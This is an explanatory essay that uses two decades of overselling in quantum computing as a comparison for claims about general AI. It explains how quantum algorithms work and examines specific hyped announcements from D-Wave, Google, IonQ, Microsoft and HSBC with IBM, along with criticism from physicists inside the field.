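# Quantum Computing Hype as Physicists' Comparison for Claims About General AI

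## What quantum computers and general AI are said to promise

A quantum computer calculates with the quantum states of atoms, electrical circuits or particles of light. General AI (AGI) is artificial intelligence that could do all or nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Companies, governments and journalists have made big promises about quantum computers for about two decades, and some physicists and computer scientists have publicly corrected them for most of that time. The same scientists now hear that general AI is close and could be a catastrophe. How much should twenty years of overselling in quantum computing make them doubt these claims about general AI?

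Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, is probably the best known of those who correct such claims. In a 2021 Quanta Magazine article, *What Makes Quantum Computing So Hard to Explain?*, he wrote that he had spent fifteen years objecting in particular to the picture of a quantum computer as a magical device that will cure cancer by trying all possible answers in parallel universes. He thought the hype had only got worse.

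### How a quantum computer works

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, each of which has two numbers called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1. Measuring a qubit gives either 0 or 1, and the probability of each result is the square of the size of its amplitude. A qubit with amplitudes 0.6 and 0.8 therefore has a 36% chance of giving 0 and a 64% chance of giving 1. A group of qubits has one amplitude for every possible string of 0s and 1s, so each extra qubit doubles the number of amplitudes. Three qubits have eight amplitudes, and fifty have more than a quadrillion.

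Unlike ordinary probabilities, amplitudes can be negative (in general they are complex numbers), so they can cancel. If a qubit is certain to read 0, applying a standard operation called the Hadamard gate makes it equally likely to read 0 or 1 when measured. If the gate acts again before any measurement, two routes lead to the result 1. One contributes an amplitude of +1/2 and the other −1/2, so they sum to zero and the result 1 never appears. The two routes to 0 contribute +1/2 each, so the qubit reads 0 with certainty. This effect is called interference. Without knowing the right answer in advance, programmers must design quantum algorithms to use interference on a large scale, so that the contributions to each wrong answer cancel and the contributions to the right one reinforce each other.

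The slogan that a quantum computer "tries every answer at once" leaves out interference. A quantum computer can hold a combination of all the candidate answers, called a superposition, and run a calculation on all of them in one pass. But as Quanta Magazine's *Thirty Years Later, a Speed Boost for Quantum Factoring* (2023) explains, reading a superposition reveals the result from only one of its components, picked at random. With a trillion equally weighted candidates and one correct answer, the chance of seeing the correct one is one in a trillion, the same as with a blind guess.

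A good quantum algorithm reduces how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem, so no single number can describe how many times faster a quantum computer is. Suppose that an ordinary method needs 2^n steps for a problem of size n, that a quantum method needs n^2, and that each quantum step takes a million times as long as an ordinary one. At n = 10, the ordinary computer is much faster, needing about a thousand steps while the quantum computer takes as long as a hundred million ordinary steps. At n = 50, the ordinary computer needs about a quadrillion steps, and the quantum computer takes only as long as 2.5 billion.

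### The known uses

People know how to arrange the interference usefully for only a few problems. Aaronson (2024) said in *Quantum Computing*, a talk to American and Indian national security officials, that he would have given much the same list of problems in 1998.

The first promised use is simulating quantum physics itself, which the physicist Richard Feynman proposed in 1981. The electrons in a molecule or a metal obey quantum mechanics, and the number of amplitudes needed to describe them soon overwhelms an ordinary computer. Qubits also have amplitudes, which a quantum computer can use to represent those of the electrons. Aaronson thinks this is probably the most important commercial use, with possible benefits for batteries, drugs, solar cells and superconductors. Kammerlander, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages*, also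 say that researchers widely expect substantial benefits in chemistry and materials science. But they place a central chemical task, finding a system's lowest energy, in the less mature half of their catalogue, among problems for which the next step is still to find suitably hard instances.

Of the promised uses of quantum computers, code-breaking has the firmest mathematical basis. RSA, a public-key encryption system, lets two parties communicate securely without first sharing a secret. Its security relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that does this efficiently by finding the period of a repeating sequence. To factor 15, for instance, one can divide successive powers of 7 by 15 and keep the remainders, which run 7, 4, 13, 1 and then repeat, so the period is 4. Raising 7 to half that period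 gives 49, whose neighbours 48 and 50 share the factors 3 and 5, respectively, with 15. For a number hundreds of digits long, the period is enormous and ordinary computers have no known efficient way to find it. A quantum computer can find it by using interference, which picks out repeating patterns.

The largest RSA challenge number publicly factored with the leading classical method has 250 digits, and Kammerlander and colleagues estimate that the work would take a single processor core roughly 2,700 years. They expect a large enough quantum computer to outperform classical methods on essentially all numbers that matter for code-breaking. Shor's method also breaks Diffie–Hellman key exchange and elliptic-curve cryptography, both also central to internet security, but it does not break all encryption. Post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand both quantum and ordinary computers,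 mostly uses problems about high-dimensional lattices, for which no one has found an efficient quantum attack.

The remaining item is search. In 1996 Lov Grover showed that a quantum computer can find one marked entry among N unsorted entries in about √N steps. The square root comes from the rule that probability is amplitude squared. With a trillion entries, the marked entry starts with a probability of one in a trillion, so its amplitude is one in a million. Each round of the algorithm adds roughly a fixed amount to that amplitude, so about a million rounds bring it close to 1, whereas checking the entries one by one could take a trillion steps.

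Whether this reduction in steps saves time depends on how long each step takes. An ordinary processor that checks a billion entries a second gets through a trillion in about 17 minutes, so the quantum computer is faster only if each of its million rounds takes less than a millisecond. If a thousand processors share the search, the limit drops to a microsecond. Kammerlander and colleagues leave square-root gains out of their catalogue because the overheads of early error-corrected machines will often cancel them out. Many of the business promises concern optimisation, where *Quantum Decoding Algorithms* (2026) notes that a square-root gain over blind search often fails to beat the best specialised classical methods. Even when a quantum computer does beat them, the gain may be worth little. In *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms*, Kapit, Love and colleagues (2025) imagine a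 scheduling problem that a laptop solves to within 1% of the optimum in minutes, where the last 1% takes weeks of supercomputer or quantum time that few delivery firms would pay for.

Theorists proved in the 1990s that Grover's square-root speedup is the best possible for blind search, so no algorithm can do for every problem what Shor's did for factoring. In November 2026, Turturean (2026) proved a much broader result in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*. If a quantum algorithm looks at its input T times, an ordinary algorithm can approximate its behaviour on most inputs with a number of looks that is only polynomial in T. Very large savings in the number of looks therefore require inputs with special structure, such as the repeating pattern that Shor's algorithm exploits. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, add that the result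 covers yes-or-no problems and that its natural counterpart for search problems is false. The result also counts looks at the input rather than running time. Still, it proves what had been a rule of thumb among critics of quantum hype. Turturean found the proof with the help of an unreleased AI model from Anthropic.

### Noisy machines and useful ones

All of these uses require a machine that works reliably, but stray fields and heat disturb qubits, and operations on them sometimes fail. If each operation on a pair of qubits succeeds 99.9% of the time, a run of a thousand operations finishes without error about 37% of the time, and a run of ten thousand about once in 22,000 attempts.

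The remedy is error correction, which spreads the information of one qubit over many. Dozens, hundreds or thousands of physical qubits, each a single unit of hardware, together encode a logical qubit, which is more reliable. In 2024, Google made one logical qubit from about a hundred physical qubits, and by Aaronson's account it lasted perhaps twice as long as the physical ones. The number of qubits in a press release therefore means little unless the release specifies which kind. A machine is fault-tolerant once it corrects errors faster than they arise, which lets its builders scale it up. Machines short of that point are called NISQ, for "noisy intermediate-scale quantum", a term from the physicist John Preskill of Caltech.

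Existing quantum computers are far less capable than the promised applications require. Preskill, in *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (2025), wrote that NISQ machines can run thousands of two-qubit operations and have limited commercial value, and that a wide variety of applications would require billions or trillions. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) gives similar estimates. With a thousand to a million operations, a quantum computer may outperform ordinary ones at tasks whose results nobody can check. Early practical uses become plausible with a million to a billion, and applications in chemistry, materials science and code-breaking require a billion to a trillion.

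Even the least capable quantum computers can reach a historic milestone, but people use the terms for it inconsistently. Preskill introduced "quantum supremacy" in 2012 for the moment when a quantum machine does something, useful or not, that no existing ordinary computer can do in reasonable time. Google claimed to have reached it in 2019 with random circuit sampling, in which the machine runs a randomly chosen sequence of operations and outputs strings of 0s and 1s. Many people now say "quantum advantage" instead, though some reserve that term for useful tasks. Hangleiter (2026), in *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*, does not require usefulness. He requires a task specified beforehand, a gap between quantum and classical performance that widens as the task grows, and a result beyond any classical machine of the day. He argues that advantage is real by that standard, while describing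 random circuit sampling as nearly useless. When he informally polled scientists in the field, fewer than half thought that anyone had achieved advantage. Aaronson (2026), in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, agrees with Hangleiter that quantum advantage is real, and regards usefulness as still an open question.

### Hype, and two claims about general AI

Hype consists of public claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence, whether or not the technology works. Whether a field is hyped therefore doesn't settle whether a particular claim about it is true. In quantum computing, Shor's algorithm is sound mathematics, but a salesman who tells a bank that a quantum computer will pick its stocks this year is hyping the kind of machine the algorithm would run on. In *Before we start on quantum*, a 2026 blog post, Aaronson complains that listeners flip between "it will change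 everything" and "it's all hype", sometimes in response to the same words from him. He is only slightly happier with listeners who settle on a mixture of the two, because a single scale from real to fake leaves out nearly everything worth knowing, such as which problems the machine helps with.

Two claims about AI are often grouped together. The first is that general AI will arrive within years rather than many decades. Definitions of general AI vary, so two writers who name the same year may still disagree if one means "as good as a typical office worker" and the other means "better than the best expert in every field." The second claim, called catastrophic AI risk, is that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower a large part of humanity.

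A person may believe that general AI will arrive soon without believing that it will be dangerous, or the reverse. An engineer may expect it in three years and think people will keep control of it, as they have of other powerful tools, while a philosopher may think it is fifty years away and see no good reason to believe anyone will be able to control it. The two claims also depend on different evidence. The pace of improvement and the cost of computing power bear on the date, whereas the danger depends on what goals such systems would have and whether people could stop them. A missed forecast is a reason to trust the forecaster less, but it is little evidence that general AI would be safe.

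Aaronson treats such questions separately. In 2022 he debated the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker on whether "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people, is a coherent idea. Aaronson gave a qualified yes, and said he did not know when AI would reach it, if ever. In July 2026 he announced that he was investing in quantum and AI start-ups. By August he thought it pretty clear that mathematical research in its familiar style was in its last year, though he doubted that the year would also be humanity's last.

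Quantum computing has a similar split. Cryptographers have known since 1994 that a large fault-tolerant quantum computer would break RSA, and they have argued ever since about when anyone will build one. Asked whether it might happen by 2030, Aaronson says that neither he nor anyone else knows. Someone who expects the machine much later can still want to replace RSA now. However, the claim that a quantum computer would break RSA rests on a proven algorithm, and no comparable proof supports the claim that general AI would be catastrophic.

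## How companies and the press overstated quantum computing

Most of the overselling takes one of four forms. A company may compare its quantum computer with a weak classical competitor, such as an ordinary computer running a slow program. It may present a useless task as useful, or a laboratory result as close to a product. Companies and journalists may also wrongly explain how the machine works, most often by saying that it tries every answer at once. A single announcement can include several of these and still be based on good science.

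### D-Wave

In February 2007 the Canadian company D-Wave demonstrated Orion, a 16-qubit machine, at the Computer History Museum in California and billed it as the first commercial quantum computer. It solved a Sudoku and drew up a seating plan. Any laptop can do both, so the demonstration gave no evidence of a speedup. Claims around it went much further. In a March 2021 blog post, *QC ethics and hype*, Aaronson lists promises he heard in the D-Wave years and was hearing again: quantum computers would soon outperform the fastest supercomputers, try exponentially many solutions at once, and solve the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest route through many cities.

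D-Wave's machines use quantum annealing. The user writes a problem so that every possible answer has an energy and the best answer has the lowest. The machine starts its qubits in an easily prepared state, then gradually changes the forces on them so that they settle into a low-energy answer. In theory, the machine is guaranteed to find the best answer if the change is slow enough, but for a hard problem that may be impossibly slow. Barati, Gore and colleagues point out in *Navigating Quantum Missteps in Agent-Based Modeling* (2025) that real annealing machines may not meet this condition, and that researchers who confuse the theory with the device claim a guarantee they don't have.

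The best-known speed claim came in 2013, when Catherine McGeoch, a computer scientist consulting for D-Wave, and her colleague Cong Wang found a newer D-Wave machine about 3,600 times faster than a standard commercial program on one set of problems. The problems matched the wiring of D-Wave's chip, while the commercial program was general-purpose. Alex Selby, a British mathematician, then wrote a program for problems with that wiring, and an ordinary computer caught up. In 2014 a team that included Matthias Troyer of ETH Zurich reported in *Science* that it found no quantum speedup on random test problems.

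This is the clearest example of comparing a quantum machine with a weak classical rival, and Barati and colleagues say that D-Wave's speedups often disappear in the same way against optimised classical algorithms. They also describe making a related mistake themselves. They translated a simple model of how neighbourhoods become segregated into the format that annealing machines accept. For a grid of 16 squares with 12 residents, the translation alone took about 1,630 milliseconds, while an ordinary simulation of the entire model took 2.5 milliseconds.

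D-Wave's later work deserves more respect than its Sudoku demonstration. In March 2024 its researchers reported a 567-qubit simulation of magnetic materials that they believed no classical computer could match. When *Science* published the work a year later, the company announced quantum supremacy on a useful, real-world problem. Groups at the Flatiron Institute in New York and at EPFL in Switzerland responded that they could simulate parts of the experiment on ordinary computers, and D-Wave replied that they had not reproduced all of it. Such disputes are normal in science, but the claim that the problem was useful is harder to defend. No customer needed the answer, and the materials were random arrangements of magnets chosen because they are hard to simulate.

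### Google's 10,000 years

Google based its October 2019 claim of quantum supremacy on a real and difficult experiment. Its 53-qubit Sycamore chip ran randomly chosen circuits and produced a million strings of 0s and 1s in 200 seconds. Google estimated that Summit, then the world's most powerful supercomputer, would need 10,000 years to do the same.

Sycamore's output was almost all noise, which made it easier for a classical computer to match. *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (LaRose, 2024) explains that Google scored the output strings by how probable each would be on a perfect machine. The score is the average of those probabilities multiplied by the number of possible strings (2^53), minus 1. A perfect machine scores 1, and a machine that outputs pure noise scores 0. Nobody could compute the score directly for the hardest circuits, so Google inferred a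 score of about 0.002 from smaller and simplified ones. At that score, a million samples hold about as much signal as 2,000 perfect ones, so a classical computer can match it by mixing 2,000 good strings with 998,000 random ones.

The 10,000 years was an estimate for one classical algorithm, not a limit on all possible algorithms, as *Solving the Sampling Problem of the Sycamore Quantum Circuits* (2021) points out. Google's paper had leaked in September, so IBM researchers were able to object two days before the official announcement. They calculated that the Summit supercomputer could perform the task in days if it stored the entire quantum state, but five years later nobody had tried it.

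Other groups found better methods, which treated the circuit as a network of small tables of numbers. A computer multiplies the tables together, and the order greatly affects how much computation is needed. *Classical Simulation of Quantum Supremacy Circuits* (2020), from the Chinese company Alibaba, brought the estimate down to weeks. *Simulating the Sycamore quantum supremacy circuits* (2021) produced a million strings on only 60 graphics processors (GPUs), but the strings were correlated, sharing many digits, whereas Sycamore's were independent. *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (2021) used one of China's Sunway supercomputers.

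The later simulations needed less computation because they only had to match Sycamore's noisy output. *Solving the Sampling Problem* obtained independent strings with a method that cuts eight links in the network. Each cut halves the quality of the output, leaving one part in 256, or about 0.4%, which is still better than Sycamore's. For each string they needed, Zhao, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Leapfrogging Sycamore*, calculated the probabilities of 1,024 related strings and kept the likeliest. This multiplies the score by about 7, the natural logarithm of 1,024, so they could do only 0.03% of the calculation and still score 0.002. Fu, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Energetic Superiority Through System-Level Quantum Circuit Simulation*, saved more work by spreading each piece of the calculation over the memory of many processors.

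| Date | Hardware | Time | Output | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2019 | Summit | Days (estimate) | Never run | LaRose |
| Feb 2020 | Summit | 195 days (estimate) | Never run | LaRose |
| May 2020 | Cluster comparable to Summit | Under 20 days (estimate) | Full task never run | *Classical Simulation of Quantum Supremacy Circuits* |
| Mar 2021 | 60 GPUs | 5 days | 1 million correlated strings | LaRose |
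| Oct 2021 | Sunway, about 42 million cores | 304 seconds | Disputed | LaRose |
| Nov 2021 | Sunway | 6.4 days | 2,000 perfect strings | Fu and colleagues |
| Nov 2021 | 512 GPUs | 15 hours | 1 million independent strings | *Solving the Sampling Problem of the Sycamore Quantum Circuits* |
| Jun 2024 | 1,432 GPUs | 86.4 seconds | 3 million independent strings | Zhao and colleagues |
| Jul 2024 | Up to 2,304 GPUs | 17.18 seconds | 3 million independent strings | Fu and colleagues |

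Sycamore needed 600 seconds for three million strings. The sources disagree about two of the entries. LaRose gives twelve hours for the May 2020 estimate, assuming that every processor runs at its full theoretical speed. He also takes the 304 seconds of October 2021 as the time for a single string, whereas Zhao and colleagues and Fu and colleagues both treat it as the time for a million correlated strings.

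LaRose treats the June 2024 result as the first outright refutation, meaning that a classical computer had done the task faster than the quantum one. A defender of Google could object that keeping only the likeliest strings raises the score without making the simulation more faithful, and Zhao and colleagues say they exploit a flaw in the measure. But Fu and colleagues also report a 14.22-second run that reached a fidelity of 0.002 without that trick. Their 17-second run used less electricity than Sycamore, 0.29 kilowatt-hours against 4.3.

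Google's 200-second result held up, but its estimate of 10,000 years for a classical supercomputer was far too high. Google deserves some credit for how quickly that estimate was revised, because it published its exact circuits and samples for others to test. Its experience is not unusual. LaRose lists eleven claims of quantum advantage made between 2019 and early 2024. By the end of 2024, classical computers had beaten two of them outright, including a 127-qubit experiment by IBM. Four more looked likely to be beaten by a near-future supercomputer, two had met weaker challenges, and three still stood, including two larger experiments by Google.

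### IonQ and the machine that does not hallucinate

IonQ, which grew out of the University of Maryland, builds quantum computers from electrically trapped atoms. In March 2021 it was preparing to become the first quantum computing company on the stock market by merging with a listed shell company. Aaronson wrote in *QC ethics and hype* that it was reportedly seeking to raise $650 million at a $2 billion valuation. The hardware worked, but neither IonQ nor anyone else had a commercially valuable use for it.

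Aaronson was troubled that by 2021 inflated claims were coming from companies with some of the best researchers in the field. In 2007 academics had found it easy to dismiss D-Wave as an outsider. Many of the newer claims, especially about simulating molecules, were not obviously false. Experts who wanted a share of the money had only to profess optimism, or at least not object too loudly. Aaronson included himself among them, since he had taken fees for consulting and for talks at hedge funds. A stock-market listing also brought in small investors, who were less able than a venture capital firm to check the companies' claims.

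The listing went ahead later that year. Aaronson criticised IonQ's marketing in a later post, *Quantum Investment Bros*, when the company was worth $17 billion. He objected that it promoted quantum computers to small investors for tasks such as recognising handwriting, where he saw virtually no basis for expecting an advantage. He also said it sold current machines to governments that mainly wanted to own one and did not understand what it was for. His third complaint was that IonQ had told the US Congress that quantum computing, unlike AI, "doesn't hallucinate" and is "deterministic".

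Hallucination is the tendency of AI language models to state falsehoods fluently. It happens because they learn to produce plausible text, which is sometimes wrong. Neither a quantum computer factoring a number nor a pocket calculator makes statements about the world, so in a sense neither can hallucinate. A language model run on a quantum computer would still make the same kinds of mistakes, because no known quantum algorithm checks whether a sentence is true.

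Calling quantum computers "deterministic" is worse, because measuring a qubit generally gives a random result. Google's 2019 experiment consisted entirely of drawing random strings. A charitable reading is that between measurements, the amplitudes of an ideal machine change according to fixed rules, and a good algorithm can make the right answer almost certain. But today's quantum computers make mistakes far more often than the ordinary chips that run AI. A legislator worried about unreliable AI would have come away with a false idea of how quantum computers work and the belief that buying one addresses the problem.

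Investors can create hype without a company's help. Aaronson had remarked that a fault-tolerant quantum computer might run Shor's algorithm before the next US presidential election. He called this a "live possibility", meaning only that he could not rule it out, and said that factoring 15 would count. People promoting IonQ's shares on Twitter announced that a famous sceptic had given in, and that his date fitted only IonQ's plans. Aaronson had mentioned IonQ only as the owner of a smaller company, and he thought its machines were well behind those of its direct competitor, Quantinuum.

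### Microsoft's topological qubits

Microsoft has spent about two decades on the topological qubit, a kind that should make few errors in the first place. In certain very thin wires cooled close to absolute zero, electrons may together behave as if each end of the wire held half of a particle. Physicists call each half a Majorana zero mode. A topological qubit would store its information jointly in these separated halves, so a disturbance at one end could not corrupt it. A useful machine might then need far fewer physical qubits. The design depends on the Majorana modes being present in the wires.

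In 2018 physicists at Delft University of Technology, working with Microsoft, reported strong evidence for Majorana modes in *Nature*. The electrical conductance of their wires rose to a particular value and stayed there, as theory predicts for such a mode. Microsoft talked that year of having a commercial quantum computer within five years. Two physicists outside the group, Sergey Frolov and Vincent Mourik, obtained more of the raw data and found that the paper had left out measurements that did not fit. The Delft team retracted the paper in March 2021 and apologised for a lack of rigour. Independent experts who reviewed the episode found no intent to deceive, and thought excitement had led the researchers to select the data they hoped to see.

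In February 2025 Microsoft announced Majorana 1, a chip with eight topological qubits, and said the design offered a path to a million qubits on a palm-sized chip. It said useful machines were years away rather than decades. A paper published in *Nature* the same day supported much less. It described a way to measure a property of the wires that a topological qubit would need. In the accompanying review file, *Nature*'s editors stated that the results were not evidence that the devices contained Majorana modes.

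Microsoft answered that it had gathered better data since submitting the paper. Henry Legg, a physicist at the University of St Andrews, argued that the company's test for a topological state could give different results for the same device depending on the range of data chosen. When Microsoft's Chetan Nayak presented newer measurements to a packed meeting of the American Physical Society in March 2025, many in the audience thought the signal too noisy to settle the question. A US defence research agency had meanwhile kept Microsoft in a programme that examines designs for large quantum computers, so at least some informed outsiders thought the approach worth pursuing. That view was reasonable for a research project, but Microsoft had announced a chip with eight working topological qubits when other physicists were not yet convinced that such qubits existed.

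### HSBC, IBM and the useful noise

On 25 September 2025 the bank HSBC (2025) announced that a trial with IBM had improved its predictions about bond trades by up to 34%. The bank called this the first known evidence that current quantum computers could be valuable in algorithmic bond trading. In a video from HSBC (2025), Philip Intallura, HSBC's head of quantum technologies, said the bank could not replicate the result with classical computing alone. A colleague added that 16 physicists and machine-learning researchers had at one point worked around the clock trying to match it.

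IBM said quantum computers could soon solve valuable problems in bond trading. Bloomberg's *HSBC Says Quantum Computing Trial Beat Wall Street Rivals* (2025) reported HSBC's claim that the result was a world-first breakthrough, and *HSBC claims a quantum computing breakthrough in bond trading* (Nolan, 2025) reported that IBM's share price jumped 5%. American Banker's *HSBC claims quantum edge in bond market* reported that the trial involved no live trades.

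The announcement concerned a real problem in bond trading. A client who wants to buy or sell a corporate bond asks several dealers for quotes. Each dealer replies without seeing the others' quotes, and the client accepts one or none. A dealer who can predict which quotes will win can price better. The paper behind the announcement, *Enhanced fill probability estimates in institutional algorithmic bond trading* (Ciceri, Cottrell and colleagues, 2025), used 16,000 such requests from 69 trading days in 2024, about 37% of which had ended in a trade. It described each request with 216 numbers, including recent prices and measures of the state of the market.

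The quantum computer transformed the data but did not predict trades. The team used the 216 numbers to set the strength of operations on 109 qubits, then measured every qubit in three ways, repeating the process thousands of times and averaging the results. This turned each request into 327 new numbers. Four ordinary machine-learning programs then learned to predict trades from either the original numbers or the new ones.

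The team's score is the probability that, given one random request that led to a trade and one that did not, the program rates the first as more likely to trade. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Numbers given to the programs | Score, testing soon after training | Score, testing a trading day later |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.63 | about 0.63 |
| Quantum step simulated without noise | 0.60 | 0.60 |
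| Quantum hardware, shorter circuit | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Quantum hardware, longer circuit | 0.97 | 0.88 |

The advertised 34% is the difference between 0.97 and 0.63, or 34 percentage points, although the paper calls it a relative gain.

The second row of the table shows that when an ordinary computer simulated the quantum step without errors, the predictions were slightly worse than with no quantum step at all. The gain appeared only on real, noisy hardware, and it was larger with the longer circuit, which gives noise more time to act. If a quantum calculation were responsible, removing the errors should have preserved or increased the benefit. In *HSBC unleashes yet another “qombie”*, a blog post written within a day or so of the announcement, Aaronson took this as close to an admission that the benefit had nothing to do with quantum speedup.

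Ciceri and colleagues also replaced the operations that link pairs of qubits with idle periods of the same length, and the hardware gave comparable results. Without those links, each qubit evolves on its own, and a laptop can calculate its behaviour. The gain therefore remained even without the part of the circuit that is hard for a classical computer to simulate. Simulating 109 qubits usually requires approximations, which might have missed a genuine quantum effect, but this test makes that explanation hard to believe.

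A score of 0.97 is suspicious in itself. Ciceri and colleagues acknowledge that the quantum step adds no information about a request. It only rearranges what the 216 numbers already contain, and random errors cannot add knowledge of the outcome. Rearranging the numbers can make patterns easier to learn, but here it supposedly took the programs from little better than guessing to nearly perfect, in a market where the bank cannot see its competitors' prices. The usual suspicion in such cases is that the answers have leaked into the data.

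Leakage can happen without anyone cheating. If a team processes all the successful requests in the morning and all the unsuccessful ones in the afternoon, while the machine's settings slowly drift, the afternoon's numbers will differ slightly from the morning's. A learning program can then "predict" the outcome by detecting when the machine processed the request.

do Carmo, Amaro Junior and Fanchini (2026), in *Generalized two-qubit Hamiltonian for Projective Quantum Feature Maps*, caught this effect in a similar experiment. They used the same general method on IBM machines to classify 171 molecules by toxicity. The original data file listed the molecules class by class. When they ran it in that order, they got gains comparable to the large ones that earlier researchers had published. When they shuffled the molecules first, the gains were much more modest. They favour the method and still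 report some benefits from it, which makes their warning more persuasive.

They did not test HSBC's data, so leakage there remains a suspicion, though some of the bank's own results fit it. Ciceri and colleagues fed identical inputs to the machine 16,000 times and saw its outputs drift slightly, and they write that they cannot rule out traces of the processing order in their data. The advantage also shrank as the gap between training and testing grew, while the score with the original numbers stayed flat. However, the team also reused the hardware's numbers for about 128,000 other requests that closely resembled the first 16,000, and still scored 0.89. This is evidence against the simplest kind of leak, but it does not rule out leakage altogether, because two nearly identical requests may well have ended the same way.

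The team also compared data smoothed by the noisy quantum hardware with unsmoothed originals, so the comparison could not separate a benefit of quantum hardware from a benefit of smoothing. In Global Trading's *Experts pour cold water on HSBC quantum computing ‘breakthrough’*, the data scientist Morten Hagen suggested that a standard statistical technique might reproduce the effect. The technique smooths the data in much the same way as the hardware did, by making many altered copies and nudging some of the values towards zero. However, Ciceri and colleagues say that adding artificial noise to their simulations did not reproduce the gain, so smoothing may not be the whole explanation.

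Selection can produce an impressive result even when every comparison is done honestly. Suppose 20 teams each try a quantum method that is no better than the classical one, and each has a 5% chance of seeing a convincing gain by luck. The chance that at least one team sees a gain is 64%. That team publishes, and the others move on. The same can happen within a single project when researchers choose among circuits, learning programs and test periods. The results that Ciceri and colleagues tabulate range from 7 points worse to 39 points better than the original numbers. With the shorter circuit and a gap of one day, the hardware did 2 points worse overall.

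Luck alone is a poor explanation for the HSBC result, because two other IBM machines gave nearly the same scores. But selection also favors mistakes that raise the quantum score, because a team will look for the bug when a mistake lowers the score but may announce a raised score without finding the mistake.

Ciceri and colleagues wrote that the size of the gain "seems questionable", that they could not explain it, and that it was not evidence that the quantum step had found real signals in the market. HSBC left out these doubts when it announced that IBM's processor had helped to unravel hidden pricing signals. Aaronson told a commenter that he would not have objected to a paper that simply reported an odd effect of noise and asked for help explaining it. He objected to the marketing campaign, which presented an unexplained result as a business advantage.

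Despite the criticism, HSBC still describes a "remarkable 34% boost" over traditional methods on a later web page about its quantum trials. It presents the trial as an example of companies using today's "noisy" quantum computers, but its description of the trial omits that the gain appeared only on noisy hardware.

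## How physicists and computer scientists test and criticise quantum claims

Most public critics of quantum hype work on quantum computing or the theory behind it. They want the field to succeed, and several have accepted money from it. They disagree about how much harm the hype does, but they tend to ask the same questions about a given claim.

### Critics inside the field

Aaronson subtitled his 2021 post on hype "the call is coming from inside the house", a reference to a horror film in which threatening calls come from the victim's own home. He had once joked that a quantum computer would kill someone only if its refrigerator tipped over. By 2021 he thought the field had a real ethical problem, because respected researchers were now involved in the hype and it had become harder to tell defensible optimism from "exaggerations verging on fraud". Aaronson told himself that he was paid as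 a consultant to dispel hype, but some people would say that taking any such fee starts a scientist towards selling snake oil, and he was not sure they were wrong. He also granted that the companies he had in mind had all produced or funded excellent research.

In the comments, the computer scientist Boaz Barak replied that quantum computing might be overhyped without being overfunded. Another commenter, Jelmer Renema, estimated that even $100 million a year from Microsoft would be half a percent of its research budget. A company can reasonably make a small bet on an unlikely success, but it becomes a problem when its marketing department describes the bet as a coming product.

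Lance Fortnow, a theorist who studies the limits of computation, answered Aaronson's post with stories of his own in *Quantum Stories* (2021). A funding agency outside the US had asked him to review a proposal to find a quantum algorithm for NP-hard problems, which include the travelling salesman problem. Few experts expect quantum computers to solve these efficiently. Fortnow wrote a scathing review, but the agency funded the project because he had not proved it impossible. He replied that, by the same reasoning, it should fund him to teleport people from Chicago to Paris.

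At a meeting sponsored by the US National Science Foundation, Fortnow suggested exploring what quantum computers cannot do. A senior researcher wanted to keep this out of the report, in case funders concluded that the field might not be a complete success. Later, a research head at a Microsoft event said the company would solve world hunger with quantum computing. A congressional staffer who had worked on the National Quantum Initiative, the US research programme, looked shocked when Fortnow mentioned high risk, as nobody had told him the technology was speculative.

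These are one person's anecdotes, but they help explain how the public can be misinformed even when researchers are honest. Fortnow says that most quantum scientists he knows are candid about the difficulties, but that this message often doesn't reach policymakers, research managers, journalists and investors. In the National Science Foundation story, however, a scientist wanted to withhold that message. Fortnow expected little practical impact in the near or medium term, though he credited the field with raising beautiful questions and producing ideas that had improved ordinary algorithms.

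Sankar Das Sarma, a University of Maryland physicist who had published more than 100 technical papers on quantum computing, objected mainly to the commercial timelines. He called himself as much in favour of quantum computing as anyone could be. *Quantum computing has a hype problem* (Das Sarma, 2022) compares building a code-breaking machine from current qubits to building a smartphone from the vacuum tubes of the early 1900s. A hundred tubes might prove the principle, he argued, but getting from the transistor to the smartphone took 60 years of hard engineering.

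Das Sarma was especially doubtful about selling NISQ machines. He asked researchers at start-ups how such a machine would speed up any hard real-world task, and their answers were convoluted. As he understood them, they argued that because nobody fully knows why ordinary machine learning works, perhaps a quantum computer could do it faster. Proposals to design drugs this way baffled him, because calculating molecular structure is a tiny part of developing a drug. He also knew of no convincing paper showing a benefit in finance, and HSBC's 2025 trial did not produce one.

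He nevertheless expected a real quantum computer to have uses that nobody can yet imagine. He declined to say when it would arrive because he could not tell whether the field was at the stage of the Wright brothers or of Leonardo da Vinci's drawings of flying machines. His harshest remark was that existing qubits brought a useful machine no closer. That now looks wrong, because Google's logical qubit of 2024 was a step towards such a machine.

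Ordinary computers improved for half a century because sales of each generation paid for developing the next. In *Quantum Hype and Quantum Skepticism* (2019), Moshe Vardi, a former editor of the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, doubted that quantum computers could fund their own improvement this way, because a thriving market needs many uses. Even a teenager writing a program invents an ordinary algorithm, but 25 years of intense research had produced only a few dozen quantum ones. He thought governments might still pay for a few critical applications.

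### Bubbles and damage to science

Victor Galitski, who like Das Sarma is a physicist at Maryland, argued in July 2021 that the hype was harming science itself. His essay, which the newsletter *Is Quantum Computing Hype Bad for Science and Investors?* (2021) reproduces at length, describes a "self-perpetuating" cycle in which the US government funds quantum computing because China does, China does so because the US does, and the big technology companies copy one another. Galitski thought this easy money was drawing gifted students away from work where they could have made a real contribution.

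Quantum computing hype also changed how physicists described their work. An experimenter who reports observing a Mott insulator, a material in which electrons block one another's movement, can publish an unremarkable paper in a modest journal. Calling the same experiment a "quantum simulation" of a Mott insulator may get it into a leading journal and attract investors.

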